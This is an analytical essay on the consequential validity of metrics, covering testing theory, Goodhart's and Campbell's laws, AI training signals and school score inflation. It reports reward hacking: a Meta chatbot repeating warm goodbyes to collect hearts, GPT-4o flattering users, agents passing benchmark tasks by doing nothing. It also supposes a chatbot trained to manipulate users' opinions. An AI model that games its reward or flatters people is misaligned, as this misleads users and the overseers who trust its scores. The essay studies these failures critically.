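# Consequential validity of evaluation metrics: what a model would learn by maximising each measure

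## How a measurement becomes a target

Assessing a measurement's consequential validity means examining the intended and unintended effects of using it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, and it applies just as well to the metrics companies use to train and choose AI systems. For example, a team that runs a chatbot might record the share of replies that users give a thumbs-up. At first, the share is a useful gauge because it drops when an update breaks something. Then the team sets out to raise it, keeping the versions of the chatbot that earn more thumbs-up and discarding the others. Some of the versions it keeps give better answers, but others may score well because they agree with the user or compliment the question, and the share looks the same either way. Judging a metric therefore requires asking both whether it is accurate and what behaviour a model would learn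 if developers trained or selected it to maximise that metric.

### Constructs, proxies and validity

The team in the example wanted to know how helpful its replies were. Helpfulness is a construct, a quality that people cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast constructs with height. A ruler gives slightly different readings each time, but if it has no bias, the average of many readings approaches the true height. People have to infer a teacher's effectiveness or a family's social standing from what they can observe. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also classifies the abilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots, as constructs.

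A proxy is something easy to observe that people measure in place of the construct, in this case a tap on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A metric is the rule that turns such observations into a number, and the choice of rule can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 replies receive 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and after an update another 1,000 receive 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Approval has doubled from 1% to 2% as a share of all replies, but fallen from 50% to 33% as a share of rated replies.

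A proxy can look sensible and still fail badly. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected for the programme were Black.

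Validity is a judgement about what a score means and how it may be used, not a property of the test itself. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) explains, for school testing, that each inference people draw from the scores and each action they take on them needs validating. The share of thumbs-up might be good evidence that last night's update broke the chatbot, but poor evidence about which of two personalities the chatbot should have. Validity also comes in degrees, as Jacobs and Wallach stress. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that the judgement must consider the social consequences of using a score, a view that has divided testing specialists ever since.

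### What chatbot companies count

Engagement metrics measure how much people use a product. Common ones are clicks, messages per conversation, session length, the share of users who return the next day, and retention, the share still active after a longer period. Approval signals are users' direct judgements of a response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, or a vote between two answers shown side by side. Users give these judgements deliberately, but they produce engagement data just by using the product.

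In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They chose the "Love Reaction", a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Their long-term measure was retention, meaning that a new user was still active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

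This evidence is weaker than it may look. Ten percentage points is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts, so the comparison is between people who often give hearts and people who hardly ever do. It is also a correlation, and cheerful users may both give hearts and stay. Above all, the argument justifies an approval signal by showing that it predicts retention, but doesn't justify using retention, an engagement metric, as a measure. People return to a chatbot because it helps them, but also from habit or loneliness, and the analysis does not separate these reasons.

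Companies still like these numbers, partly because users supply them for free. A user can give an answer about a pension a thumbs up or down in a second, though it may take decades to learn whether the answer was good. Even with one heart per thousand messages, the Meta team assembled a million training examples, a tenth of them replies with hearts. The numbers are also closely tied to revenue, since subscriptions and advertising both depend on people coming back.

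A better reason to use signals from users is that anything a team measured instead would have faults too. The usual alternative is to pay expert annotators to rate responses against written guidelines. Han and colleagues object, rightly it seems, that such ratings are also a proxy, one that reflects what researchers think users ought to want.

### Two faults

Testing specialists group the main faults under two headings. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. A writing exam that sets only short opinion essays doesn't show whether a pupil can tell a story or explain how a pump works. A thumbs-up also measures helpfulness incompletely, because the user gives it on reading the reply, before cooking the recipe or filing the tax form. Truth is surely part of helpfulness, and someone who asks a question often can't tell whether the answer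 is true.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct being measured. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides it into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A science test written in dense prose gives too low a score to pupils who know the science but read poorly. A reading test built on a passage that some pupils already know gives those pupils too high a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) adds a current example of irrelevant easiness. In a test of how well people work with an AI assistant, a candidate can paste in the task, submit the assistant's reply and score as well as a skilled user.

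Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart from users. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data helped only slightly. Users also often gave a heart to end a conversation pleasantly, so a chatbot could easily raise its score with a warm goodbye. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

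What counts as irrelevant is open to argument, as Messick acknowledges. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, a chatbot's warmth may be most of the help it gives someone in grief, but it is irrelevant to someone checking the dose of a medicine. A team therefore has to define "helpful" before it can call warmth a contaminant.

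When people only read a metric, these faults can lead them to misjudge the model. Once people start trying to raise the metric, the faults also affect how the model behaves. It can get worse at whatever the metric leaves out without losing score, and it can gain score by doing more of something irrelevant that happens to raise the metric.

### Three routes from a metric to a model's behaviour

The most direct route is training, where the metric serves as a reward signal, a score that makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

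In reinforcement learning from feedback, developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large amount of writing, and they train it further on examples of good answers. Then they give it a prompt, have it write several responses, and score them. An algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. People can't score that many responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give.

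Companies usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says its reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one such signal in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered people. Han and colleagues combined their predictor of hearts with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common regardless of why it scored well, and the chatbot doesn't have to know about the metric or aim for a high score for this to happen.

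The second route is selection. In an A/B test, developers give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. OpenAI describes doing this with a small number of users before a release, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Developers then release the version that does best on the metric, which need not have been used in training. Selection puts weaker pressure on a model than training does, because an A/B test picks from a handful of candidates, whereas the Meta team's training ran for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, spread over its three rewards. But companies update their chatbots often, and the effects of these choices accumulate.

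Selection can also happen before any user sees the candidates. Han and colleagues ran their predictor of hearts over 10,000 fixed prompts for ten versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the change in hearts during live tests. They suggest using the predictor to block any release likely to lower the rate of hearts. They would combine it with other checks, because on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone. The high correlation shows that hearts can be forecast, but it doesn't measure how well hearts track helpfulness.

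The third route is through developers, who try new instructions, training data or features, watch a number, and keep whatever improves it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, often become targets this way. OpenAI treats its own test sets as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that people disagree about what scores for a broad ability such as "reasoning" show. A team may therefore work for months to raise a number whose meaning is disputed. This route is probably the hardest to trace afterwards, because a team's habit of checking a dashboard leaves no record comparable to a training run's list of rewards and weights.

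When the same signal is used both to train a model and to test it, as thumbs ratings were at OpenAI, the test cannot expose a fault in the signal. A model trained to collect thumbs-up ratings will tend to win an A/B test that counts them.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. The better known is the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to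 collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode on a central-banking blog, describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line".

Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from an open-scholarship project, traces that version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Her version is snappier, but it leaves out that Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two things. A count of money or thumbs ratings can stay accurate while its link to what people cared about breaks down.

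The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from studying how governments evaluate their programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with reaching it before Goodhart, and independently. Campbell's law holds that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

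Campbell adds that pressure on a measure can also corrupt the process being measured. One of his examples was judging police departments by the share of crimes they solved. Some departments made the figure inaccurate by leaving complaints off the books until they had solved them. Others undermined justice itself by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to further burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed. For the chatbot team, Goodhart's law points to the risk that the share of thumbs-up will stop tracking helpfulness, and Campbell's law adds the risk that the conversations themselves will get worse.

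Goodhart's law rests on limited observation of a few countries' monetary statistics, and Campbell called the evidence for his own law mostly anecdotal, so neither is a law in the sense that physics has laws. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several failures that are all called Goodhart's law. They also describe the problem as one of degree, which arises when people use a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Optimising the metric may do good up to that point, but neither law helps to locate it.

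A formal model does better, but it relies on strong assumptions. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a scoring formula, such as a lender's credit score, to honest data and then publishes it. The formula gives each input a weight, b. Future applicants can inflate an input by an amount a, which costs them (c/2)a², where c measures how hard that input is to fake. Inflating it adds ba to the applicant's score, so the applicant does best by choosing a = b/c, and the score is then too high by b²/c. With b = 2 and c = 4, the applicant inflates the input by half a unit and gains a full point. Doubling the weight quadruples the error. The input that was most informative in the honest data therefore attracts the most faking, much as the measures of money that central banks chose broke down worst.

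In this version of the model, the error is the same for every applicant, so the statistician can subtract it and predict as well as before. Applicants keep manipulating their scores even though they no longer gain anything by it, because anyone who stopped would score too low. But the correction works only because the statistician knows c. A chatbot team doesn't know c for a warm goodbye or a compliment. All it can reasonably guess is that both take very little effort to produce, so c is close to zero, and in the formula the error grows without limit as c approaches zero.

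## Consequential validity in testing theory and in AI evaluation

A chatbot that says warm goodbyes to collect hearts has become worse, but that alone doesn't show that hearts are a bad measure. Testing specialists have debated since at least the 1980s whether the harmful effects of using a school or job test count against the test's validity. When a school uses a test to move children into classes where they learn less, some conclude that the test isn't valid for that purpose. Others reply that the scores mean what they always meant, and that the school made a bad decision with them.

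### Messick's single judgement

Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, framed the dispute. Before him, textbooks usually divided validity into three types. A test had content validity if its questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores agreed with an outcome such as later grades, and construct validity if its scores reflected the quality it was meant to measure. Messick thought this division was fragmented and incomplete, partly because it treated the types as substitutes for one another.

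In a long 1989 chapter and a shorter 1995 article, he proposed replacing them with a single judgement of how far evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of interpretations and actions" based on scores. He called the whole judgement construct validity. The word "actions" matters most here because it brings the effects of using a test into the judgement.

Messick distinguished six aspects of construct validity so that nobody would overlook one. In a school writing exam, the content aspect concerns whether the tasks cover the kinds of writing that matter, and the substantive aspect concerns whether pupils plan and compose during the exam rather than recite a memorised essay. The structural aspect concerns how the marks add up. If perfect spelling can make up for having no argument, the total misrepresents how good writing works. The generalisability aspect concerns whether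 pupils would do about as well on other topics, with other markers or on another day. The external aspect concerns whether the scores rise and fall with other measures of writing and stay fairly independent of measures of something else, such as neat handwriting. The consequential aspect covers the intended and unintended effects of interpreting and using the scores, in the short and the long term.

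He also laid out the judgement in a four-cell table. The columns separate interpreting a score from using it, and the rows separate two grounds for doing either.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and usefulness for the purpose |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus the values that the interpretation carries | All of the above, plus social consequences |

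Suppose an employer buys a test of "leadership". The top left cell covers the evidence that the scores reflect leadership. The top right adds evidence that leadership matters in this particular job and that testing for it is worth the cost. The bottom left covers the values in the interpretation of the scores, including those implied by the test's name. A high score for "leadership" sounds like praise, but the same answers might not if they were labelled "dominance". The bottom right adds what happens to applicants, the firm and everyone else once the employer hires by the score.

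Messick conceded that the cells overlap, since consequences are a kind of evidence and interpreting a score is already using it. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends most of his account but calls the table a mistake. Readers treated its parts as separate subjects, a habit Messick had hoped to break.

### When a bad effect counts against validity

Messick rejected the idea of "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, although writers usually credit him with inventing it. He wrote that evidence about consequences "should not be viewed in isolation as a separate type of validity", because the effects of using a test help to show what its scores mean and so belong with the rest of the evidence about meaning. The phrase is still used, mostly as a name for the consequential aspect of validity.

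Messick also held that a harmful effect counts against the validity of a test's use only if someone can trace it to one of the two faults, construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. For example, few applicants from a poor district might pass a test for electricians. If they fail because the questions are in dense prose, and the job needs little reading, the harm comes from irrelevant variance and the test is at fault. If they fail because the local schools never taught wiring, the scores are correct, and Messick would class the harm as a problem of social policy, though it is just as real.

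Under Messick's rule, it also matters "how the consequences came about and what determined them", so the size of a harm does not show whether a test has a validity problem or how serious it is. Claims of good effects also need evidence. In the 1990s many reformers promoted portfolios and practical tasks on the promise that they would improve teaching, and Messick wanted proof of the improvement as well as proof that the side effects were small.

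He included potential consequences as well as actual ones, though "with some trepidation", because forecasting is hard. He argued that forecasting helps people decide where to look for side effects and what evidence to collect, and gives them time to make the most of good effects or prevent bad ones. Forecasts don't have to be right to be useful in these ways. For example, a school that wrongly expects a new exam to frighten its pupils loses little by asking them whether it does.

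He suggested looking for likely side effects by comparing the proposed use of a test with rival proposals. An employer who plans to raise productivity by selecting staff with a test, for example, could compare that plan with training existing staff. People who favour one plan will be quick to point out the drawbacks of the other. This advice is sensible but not a full method, and the 1995 article contains no evidence on how often such forecasts of side effects come true.

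### The case for keeping consequences inside validity

In 1993 Shepard proposed organising any study of validity around a few plain questions, which the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) quotes with approval. They include what the testing practice claims to do and what effects, helpful or harmful, the test has on the system around it beyond its stated aims.

American special education shows why Shepard thinks the second question belongs to validity. In the early 1970s, California schools used IQ tests to place children in separate classes for pupils whom officials called "educable mentally retarded". One district argued that Black children who scored below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons. In 1972 a federal court stopped the practice in *Larry P. v. Riles*, partly because the separate classes gave more attention to grooming and social skills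 than to academic work. In 1982 a National Research Council panel that Messick helped to lead considered the wider problem and reasoned that children are placed in order to teach them more effectively. If the separate classes teach badly, the scores aren't valid for placing anyone in them, however well the test measures current mental functioning. Shepard adds that the same IQ test might be valid in a study of how alcohol in pregnancy affects children.

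This argument stretches the tracing rule, because much of the harm came from poor classes, which would have been poor whatever test the schools had used. Shepard's case rests instead on the top right cell of the table, because the district had claimed that the scores were useful for matching children to teaching, and they weren't. The United States Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had used intelligence tests to choose people for better jobs, without evidence that the scores were related to performance in those jobs. The court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

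Shepard makes two further arguments. First, test makers always design for a use, so it would be odd to ignore that use when judging the test. Someone writing a reading test, for example, knows from the start whether it is for adults or eight-year-olds. Second, courts, parents and officials have learned to take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose", so narrowing the word now would be a "bait-and-switch". This second argument is weaker because it is about vocabulary, and a profession can redefine a term if it does so openly.

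She treats only some concerns about a test as relevant to its validity. If children who write well get low scores because they have never used the computer interface, the test is less valid. The price of the test and a school's ability to afford the computers have no bearing on its validity.

Studying a test's consequences could go on forever, so Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, offered a way to limit the work. In his argument-based approach, testers write down the chain of claims that leads from a score to a decision, then focus on those that matter most and look least secure. His example is an algebra test that decides whether new college students go straight into calculus or take a remedial course first. The decision assumes that calculus requires these algebra skills, that the test covers them and that the remedial course teaches them. Less obviously, it also assumes that high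 scorers would gain nothing from the remedial course. If everybody does better in calculus after taking that course, the test may be useless for deciding who should take it, even if it ranks students perfectly.

Kane's approach depends on someone thinking of the right assumptions. Messick noticed that Kane's analysis of the algebra test didn't examine the use of a total score, which lets a student's strength in some skills hide a weakness in others. The Center for Assessment warns that testers who try to map every claim and counterclaim can find the job so complicated that they never begin.

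### The case for keeping them apart

Critics of consequential validity agree that consequences matter but object to treating them as part of validity. The testing specialist James Popham summarised this objection in the title of a 1997 article, "Consequential Validity: Right Concern–Wrong Concept". William Mehrens used a medical example the same year. If a man has a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer, whether the reading indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows helps him. Similarly, a thermometer is no less accurate if the doctor who reads it prescribes the wrong drug.

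In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues went further and defined validity without any reference to how a test is used. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, and the consequences of using the test do not affect it. They accept that the definition "covers less ground", because a test that meets it may still be biased or predict poorly. Shepard objects that scores nearly always have several causes. If IQ scores depend on both intelligence and practice with similar questions, the definition is little help in judging the mixture.

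Cizek makes the fullest version of the case in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, published in the same journal issue as Shepard's article. He separates the question of what test scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a given purpose, and argues that evidence on one can't make up for missing evidence on the other. For example, a close match between an end-of-course biology exam and the curriculum doesn't by itself justify withholding diplomas from students who fail. If requiring students to pass persuaded more of them to stay in school, that would be a good reason to keep the requirement, but it wouldn't show that the exam measures biology.

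Cizek proposes that testers first establish what a score means and then justify each use separately, with evidence about its consequences and costs, the alternatives to testing, and basic fairness. He would borrow methods from programme evaluation, a field with long experience of judging whether a policy is worth having and of handling the politics around it. Probably the best argument for separating the two questions is that when "validity" covers both, people can mistake good evidence about measurement for a justification of use. Nobody then justifies the use properly, and decisions about it go to whoever is loudest or best funded.

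Cizek also says that nobody has ever produced the integrated judgement of meaning and use that Messick called for. Shepard answers that Cizek is looking for a single document when he should look for programmes of research, such as the long series of studies on the use of SAT scores in college admissions. The Center for Assessment mentions a "validity scorecard" from 2019, in which a testing company and a group of states rated the evidence for each of their claims. This weakens Cizek's claim, though readers of such a scorecard must still weigh the ratings against one another.

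Cizek allows one exception, which matters for AI. In rare cases, he agrees, what happens after testing does bear on what the scores mean. His example is an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line into cartons while observers judged their speed. The line stood very close to the workers, and the men, whose arms were longer on average, found the space cramped and failed more often. Their higher failure rate revealed that the test had partly measured arm length.

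### What the Standards require and what testers do

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish the profession's rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. It names five sources of evidence: the test's content, how people go about answering it, its internal structure, the relation of its scores to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Cizek would remove consequences from the list, so the profession has, on paper, adopted the position closer to Shepard's.

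No new edition has replaced that text yet. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people who are to revise it, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still holding joint sessions to report progress and invite comments. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that the members of the profession surveyed wanted the next edition to cover AI and machine learning.

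Testing practice falls well short of the rules. *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in the *European Journal of Psychological Assessment*, cites a 2008 review by Cizek and two colleagues, which found that test developers and users rarely draw on the concept. Educational testers discuss it most, while clinical and occupational testers have shown "little to no enthusiasm". The editorial attributes this to how psychologists define a test. Developers are responsible for a hiring manager who misreads the report if the report and the manager's training count as parts of the test, but not if the test is just a set of questions. The Center for Assessment says developers and users each tend to think checking the consequences is the other's job.

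Cizek takes this neglect as a sign that the profession has asked for something impossible. Shepard replies that a kind of research can be rare and still be the right kind. Neither view is much help with AI, where companies now make decisions using metrics whose developers have collected even less evidence.

### How the idea reached AI

Jacobs and Wallach brought consequential validity into computing as one of seven aspects of construct validity. They express it as two questions: "How is the world shaped by using the measurements?" and "What world do we wish to live in?"

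Their example of health costs as a proxy for health needs shows how a team can find a fault by looking at consequences. A model can predict future costs accurately, so a developer who checked only its predictions might have found nothing wrong. Researchers looked further because only a small share of the patients one model selected were Black, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. This harm easily passes the tracing rule, because differences in access to care, a source of construct-irrelevant variance, kept people out of programmes that could have helped them.

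The measure also directly caused the harm in another of their cases, which comes from Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into an account during a one-month window that began on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

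Jacobs and Wallach go further than Messick. They would have people stop using a measurement wherever its consequences compromise values those people want to uphold, even if no one can find a fault in the measure. For example, a designer might base the height of a kitchen worktop on a perfect measurement of a person's standing height, and the worktop could still be out of reach from a wheelchair. To apply the tracing rule, one first has to say what the measurement was meant to represent. If it was meant to represent comfortable reach, it left out people who sit, which is construct underrepresentation. If it was meant to represent only standing height, the fault was in the design rather than the measurement.

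Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define consequences more broadly still, to include the effects of the measuring process itself. They also want developers to define a concept exactly, in writing, before building anything to measure it. Suppose a team wants to measure how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. Reading distressing material may exhaust the annotators, and the team may neglect the groups it leaves off its list. If the company then suppresses whatever the measure flags, it may also block a disabled person who wants help writing about their own life.

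These effects deserve attention, but they have different remedies. An exhausted annotator needs better working conditions, which a better metric would not provide. The blocked writer's case probably does point to a fault in the metric, if the metric reacts to words that appear in demeaning text and can't tell abuse from someone's account of suffering it. Wallach and colleagues call consequential validity the "widest-ranging" of their lenses, and the tracing rule helps narrow it.

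In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) come closest to discussing metrics as training targets. Their framework includes consequential validity as one of five forms of validity, and they list unintended incentives among the risks to it, where the criteria "encourage gaming rather than genuine learning". They also warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure the ability developers care about, further training may amount to teaching to the test.

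They side with the testing specialists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who objected to folding every form of validity into construct validity. They argue that if a model's score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad reliably predicts how it will do on textbook linear algebra, people can use the score to make that prediction, even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" is. Claiming that the model reasons like a human expert would take far more evidence. This advice is risky for a reward signal, because a correlation across existing models may vanish once developers train on the score, as Goodhart warned of the money supply.

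In discussing the consequences of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Salaudeen and colleagues focus on people who read too much into high scores. An employer might mistake a high score for general reasoning ability and replace staff with a system that can't do the work. Their example doesn't address what a model would learn if its developers trained it to raise its GPQA score.

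Language models that grade other models' answers make the gap more pressing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use these judges both to evaluate finished systems and to supply reward signals. A fault in a judge can therefore mislead people who read its scores and also shape the next model. The main evidence for the judges has been that their scores agree with human ratings, but human raters have often worked from vague or inconsistent instructions, which weakens that evidence.

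Most of the 2026 work on validity concerns what benchmark scores mean. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks together, on the grounds that developers have validated few if any of them and a comparison with any single one might be worthless. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a finding that automated judges overstated the success of attacks on models by a factor of three to four. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, notes that scores justify decisions to release AI agents, but lists only content, criterion, and convergent and discriminant evidence under construct validity, and leaves out consequences. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives consequences more weight, and finds the lack of evidence for construct validity alarming because research and business rely so heavily on benchmarks.

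There is also a theoretical reason for leaving consequences out. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that Messick's expansion makes construct validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. The paper proposes starting with a nomological network, a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe, and treats Kane's arguments and Borsboom's causes as complements to that map. Its criticism of breadth is fair given how people use Messick's idea, but it is less damaging to the tracing rule, which covers only harms with a particular kind of cause.

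### Does trained behaviour count as a consequence?

Messick wrote mainly about people who take tests, but his definitions are broad enough to cover a model in training. By a "score" he meant any summary of consistent behaviour, and he explicitly included scores for "objects or institutions". Training a model to raise a score is a way of using the score, and he counted the unintended effects of use as consequences. On those terms, the behaviour a model learns from a metric is a consequence of the metric.

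It differs from his usual cases in one respect: he worried mostly about scores that are too low, which hurt the people who receive them. With a reward signal, the trouble tends to come from scores that are too high, and the harm falls on users. So a team has to establish both that the metric changes the model's behaviour and that the behaviour affects people. For example, the team could prove that its metric rewards flattery and still not know whether flattery hurts anyone.

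Many failures easily satisfy the tracing rule. The fond goodbyes came from construct-irrelevant variance. If a chatbot learns to sound sure of things that are false, the cause is probably construct underrepresentation. Caban reports an especially clear case from a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Training on those tasks as a reward signal would therefore reward agents for doing nothing.

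Some harmful behaviour rightly fails the test. A company might measure precisely how far its chatbot shifts users' political opinions, then train it to shift them further. The chatbot may become manipulative, but the metric has neither fault as a measure of persuasion. A better measure would only make the harm worse. The remedy is to stop training the chatbot to persuade, and the right question to ask is Cizek's second, whether anyone should use the score for this purpose.

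Retention is harder to classify. It can be an exact count of the people who come back. If a chatbot trained on it makes people dependent, whether the metric was invalid depends on what the company said it measured. A company that called retention a measure of helpfulness has a validity problem, because people also return for reasons unrelated to help. But the company seems to avoid the rule if it claimed only to measure return visits.

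The top right cell of Messick's table closes most of this loophole because it requires evidence that a score is relevant to the purpose for which people use it. A company that trains its chatbot on retention presumably has some purpose for doing so. If the purpose is to make the chatbot helpful, the company needs evidence that retention tracks helpfulness, whatever it calls the metric. If the purpose is only to keep people coming back, the metric is valid, and any objection has to be to the purpose itself.

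Training also weakens Cizek's case for keeping meaning and use apart. The golf-ball experiment, which he treats as a rare exception, is close to what normally happens when a metric becomes a reward signal. The Meta team learned something about what hearts measure from the fond goodbyes, just as the men's failures showed that arm length played a part. Use also changes what later scores mean, as Goodhart's law predicts, so a developer can't settle the score's meaning once and then decide separately whether to train on it.

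The tracing rule needs one amendment, because "variance" refers only to differences among scores already collected. Suppose that no existing chatbot begs its users to stay. Begging then explains none of the differences between the chatbots' session lengths, so an analyst would find no sign of it in those numbers. A model in training could still discover begging and earn a high score. The metric had this fault all along, since it would have rewarded any chatbot that begged. To catch such a fault beforehand, a developer has to consider behaviour that nobody has yet seen, which is the forecasting that Messick approached with trepidation. Unlike Messick, developers can train a small trial model on the metric and look at what it does. Schools have no comparable way to observe the effects of ten years of exams in advance.

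## What happened when school test scores became targets

American schools are the best-measured case of a metric changing the behaviour it measures. During the 1990s several states began to reward or punish schools, teachers and pupils according to scores on a statewide test. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended the practice to the whole country by requiring states to test elementary pupils every year, rate schools by the results and step in where scores improved too little. Scores on many state tests rose quickly, but people disagreed about how much of the rise reflected learning. Researchers use the term "score inflation" for gains that don't reflect an improvement in what pupils know or can do.

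### Checking one test with another

Researchers estimate score inflation with an audit measure, a separate measure of the same construct that nobody is trying to raise. For state tests, the audit measure is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP, because it produces no scores for individual schools or pupils. Preparing would also be hard, since each pupil answers only some of a large pool of questions.

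The researchers compare how much one grade's average score in one state changed between two years on the state test and on NAEP. Because the tests use different scales, the researchers divide each gain by that test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Suppose the state average rises from 60 to 64 with a standard deviation of 10, and the NAEP average rises from 210 to 213 with a standard deviation of 30. The gains are 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations, so the estimated inflation is 0.3. That would be large compared with the effect of class size in Tennessee, where third-graders in small classes read about 0.25 standard deviations better than those in large ones.

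Pupils may not try hard on NAEP because it doesn't count, but if their effort is equally low in both years, both averages are too low and the gain is still right. A more serious problem is that NAEP and the state test may cover different material. If teachers taught their state's curriculum well, pupils could make real progress that NAEP doesn't measure. A larger gain on the state test than on NAEP is therefore evidence of inflation, but not proof.

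### Kentucky, Texas and the later record

Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that NAEP had shown the state gains to be "bogus". Many Kentucky teachers also had doubts. They told Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*) that the first gains in their schools came far more from test preparation and familiarity with the test than from better knowledge or skills.

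In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Politicians and journalists called the resulting gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the country as a whole.

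The state test also showed Black pupils catching up with white pupils. By 1998 the gap in average scores was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had grown slightly. Some of the apparent narrowing may have occurred because the state test was too easy, since pupils who already answer nearly everything correctly have little room to improve. But an easy test also limits the average gain, so gains on a harder test would probably have differed even more from those on NAEP.

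Klein and colleagues had become interested in Texas because of an odd result from 1997. That spring they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' average scores on the state test barely correlated with their averages on these tests, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. The 20 schools were all from one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample, so this result is suggestive at most.

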